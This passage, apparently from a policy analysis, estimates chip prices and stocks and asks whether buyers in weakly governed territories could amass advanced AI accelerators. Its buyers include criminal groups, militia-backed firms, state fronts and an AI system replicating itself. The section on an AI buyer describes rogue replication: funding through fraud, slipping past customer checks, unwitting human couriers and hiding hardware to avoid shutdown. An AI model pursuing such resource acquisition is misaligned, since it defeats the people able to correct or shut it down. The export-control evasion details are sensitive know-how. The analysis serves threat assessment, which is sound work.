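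In China, the cost of 1,000 current accelerators has risen about sevenfold since mid-2025. Even a buyer with $400 million might not get them. Resellers in Shenzhen said B300 servers had sold out, and anyone who wanted a machine immediately had to take H200s, H100s or even A100s. The American market is looser. 方 reports that renting a B300 there cost $7.19 an hour in late November, down from $7.72 in October, while the Chinese rental price rose nearly 10 per cent in the second half of November.

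The price a buyer in Somalia or Myanmar would pay therefore depends mostly on whether the seller could sell the chips at the Shenzhen price instead. This is by far the largest uncertainty in the purchase cost.

The last row of the table needs an estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2026. It was around 20 million H100-equivalents a year earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that it had tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued through 2026:

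20 million + (13 million × 2.5) ≈ 53 million

Owners will have retired some old chips, so the table uses 50 million. A lower figure would make little difference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an earlier total of more than 15 million, and 5,000 B300s would be less than 0.1 per cent of even that.

But most of the stock is out of reach. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their share has not changed, other owners hold about 15 million H100-equivalents, more than a thousand times the largest lot in the table.

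The three lots would also have different uses. Together, a hundred B300s have about 29 terabytes of memory, enough to run at least one copy of almost any existing model. Training a leading model would take several thousand B300s, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Hatszoros áron árulják az Nvidia chipjeit Kínában* (2026), and the largest companies use far more.

### Four possible buyers

No public case shows any of these buyers assembling 1,000 current accelerators in a poorly governed territory. The table gives a judgement of how each would fare, based on the cases and prices above.

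| Buyer | Money | Credible company | Willing seller | Last border | Keeping the chips | Limiting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local criminal group | Usually too little | Hard | Small dealers | Fairly easy | Risk from rivals and raids | Money |
| Firm protected by a militia or officials | Perhaps, at the US price | Hard outside its own territory | Hard without help abroad | Easy | Depends on the protector | Credible company |
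| Front for a foreign state | Enough | Possible | Uncertain | Easy | Fairly safe | Willing seller |
| AI system acting through people | Unknown | Only through those people | Same as for the people it uses | Depends on the people | Very hard | Keeping the chips |

#### A local criminal group

Most criminal groups could not afford the chips. The Dubai scam compounds described earlier each took in about $6 million a year. Thirteen servers would cost more than a year of that revenue at the US price and more than six years of it at the Shenzhen price. The few groups with billions of dollars could afford 1,000 chips, but they have little obvious use for so many and would face the same questions from suppliers as any other buyer.

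#### A firm with a powerful protector

A phone company or casino operator whose partner commands the local militia has some advantages. The partner may control the customs post, and the firm may already have foreign suppliers and a bank account abroad. A large firm of this kind might be able to afford 1,000 chips at the US price.

Suppliers are the bigger obstacle. According to Caijing's summary of a statement by prosecutors in the Keelung case, buyers of B300 servers must be on Nvidia's white list and sign an end-use declaration. An order for eight or more servers also triggers a site inspection. Even an order for 100 chips, which would take 13 servers, would meet that threshold.

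The company at the centre of the Keelung case bought its servers from Super Micro in three batches. Prosecutors allege that senior people at Nvidia's Taiwan branch and Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary helped with the purchases, that another company advanced the money, and that the group set up a firm in Japan as a transit point. The company needed all this to buy about 1,000 chips in Taiwan, where AI servers are ordinary goods. A firm from a militia-held border town would need similar help from people who had never heard of it.

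The commander protecting the firm might seize the servers once they arrived. At the US price, 125 of them cost $69 million, but they might sell for $375 million in Shenzhen. If he learned that, he would have to decide whether his share of the firm's future profits was worth more than the machines. The risk is much greater with 125 servers than with three. It is inferred from prices, since there seems to be no published case of a militia seizing accelerators.

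#### A front for a foreign state

A foreign government can supply the money and lend its front company a real business. State ownership doesn't necessarily stop a company from obtaining restricted chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports. But China Telecom operates in the country with the world's largest grey market, so its case is weak evidence of what a front company in Libya could get.

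Russia is a better guide. Its chip supply seems to have collapsed after 2024 despite the state's support. A front company for a state can therefore complete every step it controls and still fail because nobody will sell to it, or because Chinese buyers offer more.

A government that obtained 5,000 B300s would also usually want them at home, under its own guards, rather than in a weakly governed territory. Such a territory makes more sense as a transit point, or as a site for a small installation that the government wants to be able to deny.

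### An AI system as the buyer

Researchers use the term "autonomous replication" for an AI system that runs copies of itself on computers outside its developer's control and obtains the money and hardware to keep them running. They mostly study whether anyone could shut such a system down, and they discuss chips as one of the things it would need.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It reasoned that even a small share of existing online fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the US price, that would buy thousands of current accelerators. METR accepted that an AI system's lack of a legal identity might limit purchases, but doubted that basic customer checks would prevent them. It also pointed to gaming cards as another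 source, estimating that they made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running models.

This is evidence that an AI system could get some hardware, but weaker evidence that it could gather thousands of accelerators in one lawless place, because METR was considering many small, scattered sites. Checks on large orders of data-centre chips have also become stricter since 2024.

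The UK's AI Security Institute tested some of the necessary skills in *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tasks that includes getting computing power and money. Models from early 2025 could do many of the individual tasks, such as renting a server, but struggled with identity checks. Models have since improved so much that those earlier failures are no longer reassuring.

Scale is a more lasting obstacle. To get more computing power, a system has to earn more, pay more people and place more orders, which gives investigators more to find. Fraud may be hard to prevent, but large purchases of specialised servers from a few companies are easier to monitor. The system could therefore be very hard to eliminate but still be shut out of most of the world's chip supply.

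People acting for an AI system would not need to know what they were part of. One of the middlemen in Caijing's account says he brought two B300 servers to China from Japan, one in March and one in April 2026. A friend had told him they were worth 60,000 to 70,000 yuan each. He later looked up the price and found that the two were worth more than 10 million yuan together. The buyer was presumably human, but a courier who knew so little would have been just as useful to an AI system.

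The same story shows why the last step is so hard for this buyer. The courier felt cheated when he learned the price, and another courier might have kept the next server. A human owner can visit the building, threaten a partner or at least recognise a face. An AI system would depend on guards and technicians who could sell a server for more than they would otherwise earn in a lifetime, in a place with no police to call. It could pay them well and have them watch one another, but it could not easily punish them if they stole.

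If an AI mainly wanted to run copies of itself, it would have little reason to risk 1,000 chips in such a territory. It could buy or rent a few servers at a time in ordinary countries and have less to lose at each site. It would need thousands of chips in one place only to train a successor.

### The argument for thousands

The case that an operator could assemble thousands rests on four premises:

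1. Enough chips exist. Five thousand B300s are about one part in 4,000 of the world's stock, and in November 2026 sellers elsewhere in Asia offered thousands that they could no longer use for Chinese customers. But those owners have lawful alternatives. Stan reports that data centres in Asia are trying to rent their spare capacity to American companies, and that Nvidia still expected demand to exceed supply by a wide margin. Few of them need to take a chance on a stranger.

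2. Smugglers have already delivered thousands. Shreya's shipments to Russia are well documented, and American prosecutors allege deliveries to China on the same scale or larger. Every one of those operations, however, supplied a large economy with working ports and companies ready to use the machines. Several also relied on suppliers who have since become more careful or stopped selling.

3. A buyer can reach a large total through repeated small deals. One thousand chips is only four or five orders of the size that Epoch AI cites from traders in Shenzhen. But one failed order can expose the others, and the chips age while the buyer collects them.

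4. The last border is easy to cross. The mining machines in Libya and Abkhazia suggest as much, and 625 servers weigh only about 80 tonnes, which is a few lorry loads. But somebody has to obtain the servers first.

Only the fourth premise depends on weak government, and it concerns one of the easier steps. The argument therefore works best for a buyer who could also have obtained thousands of chips elsewhere.

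### The argument for small lots

The opposite argument is that suppliers would be suspicious, because a company in a place with hardly any data centres has no convincing reason to order 125 AI servers. A front abroad could place the order, as in the Chinese cases, but it would also have to be convincing, and the inspection of orders for eight or more servers makes that expensive. The argument therefore supports only a weaker claim, that large orders need a real business outside the territory or a very convincing fake one.

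Buyers in such a territory would also have to compete with buyers in China. A smuggler with 1,000 B300s can sell them in Shenzhen for about $400 million, to customers he already knows, so a buyer elsewhere has to match that price or find a seller without access to the Chinese market. This is a serious obstacle at the end of 2026, but it may not last. According to 方, companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese-made chips. President Trump has also said that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China within two or three years, once a newer generation is out. Either change would lower prices in China and leave smugglers looking for other customers.

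A third reason to expect small lots is that nobody has publicly reported any data-centre accelerators in Myanmar's borderlands. But seizures can badly understate what a territory holds, as they did with satellite terminals there, so the lack of reports is weak evidence about anywhere that soldiers have not searched.

Finally, a criminal group or a commander who cares only about profit would probably sell thousands of chips rather than keep them in a lawless place, because selling would make more money. A buyer would have reason to keep them if it wanted the computing power itself and needed to hide it from courts and inspectors. Such a buyer might be a foreign intelligence service or an AI system that expected people to shut it down.

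Both arguments depend on whether a buyer without a Chinese customer could find a well-placed seller abroad, which is uncertain. With such a seller, a rich buyer could pay the price and get the chips across the last border. Without one, the buyer would have to rely on dealers who seldom have more than a few hundred chips to sell and apparently have no B300s at the moment.

### How far the evidence from China carries over

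The Chinese cases are most informative about the steps before the chips get near China. A front company that deceived Dell or Lenovo would have succeeded in the same way if the servers had been going to Yemen. The consignment sizes, the forged papers and the months that passed before anyone intervened are reasonable guides for a different destination, as long as the declared buyer is equally plausible.

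The dealers depend on China's large, established market, whereas a dealer in Mogadishu might have only one possible customer and would have to demand full payment in advance. The estimate of "four or five typical orders" for 1,000 chips assumes a market like China's, which Mogadishu doesn't have.

Some of those dealers serve foreigners. HardverFokusz.hu identifies the Shenzhen trader with Russian and Iranian customers as Jason Cheng and describes the customers as private individuals. This suggests orders of a few machines rather than hundreds, although an individual could be buying for a larger customer.

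Even in an established market, small deals often go wrong. Caijing describes the sale of four servers with AMD chips in Hong Kong in September 2026. The buyer had inspected the machines and wanted to take two away that day. First the two sides argued over who should pay part of the Chinese sales tax. Then the middlemen's dollar payment failed because their company's account was normally dormant. A mainland trading company took over the payment, customs papers and freight, and the middlemen earned nothing. In northern Mali, many people would offer to help an operator, but far fewer companies would be able to take over those tasks when a deal ran into trouble.

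Evidence from China therefore probably overstates what dealers could supply elsewhere. It is less misleading about a single large purchase through a front company, which depends more on the front company than on the destination.

### A better-connected neighbour

An operator who managed to assemble 1,000 chips would probably do so in a country with good airports, banks and data centres. Moving them to a weakly governed place would mean crossing another border, make theft more likely, and put the chips further from potential buyers if the operator decided to sell. Anyone who only needed the computing power could leave the chips where they were and use them over the internet.

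Chinese companies have often made that choice. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in summer 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network. Physical smuggling also tends to involve a working site in a third country. A man whose company buys servers for Chinese clients told Caijing that machines from Nvidia's main agents have to be switched on there before they can be shipped on through Hong Kong.

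Suitable countries are fairly common. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The remaining 18 per cent would be around 9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, spread over many countries. Another 125 servers would not look unusual in a large data-centre market such as Malaysia's.

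But it has just become harder to buy servers in the best-connected neighbouring countries. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Dell and Super Micro passed the message on to buyers. The halt may last only until the companies work out how to comply with the November rule. Until it ends, a new front company in Bangkok cannot order servers for Myanmar through the normal channel, whatever paperwork it has.

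Other neighbours have easier rules but smaller markets. Exports of accelerators to Kenya, which borders Somalia, apparently need no US licence, but an order for 1,000 B300s would stand out in Nairobi. India, which borders Myanmar, has a much larger market and was Shreya's base, but US sanctions on Shreya have since made the risks clearer to Indian traders and their banks.

A neighbouring country also has police who can find the building and courts that can order a seizure. An operator who feared this more than theft might still prefer the weakly governed side of the border, at least for part of the equipment. That could be reasonable for a few dozen servers, but with 625, the operator would be putting at least $344 million worth of machines within reach of whoever controlled the territory.
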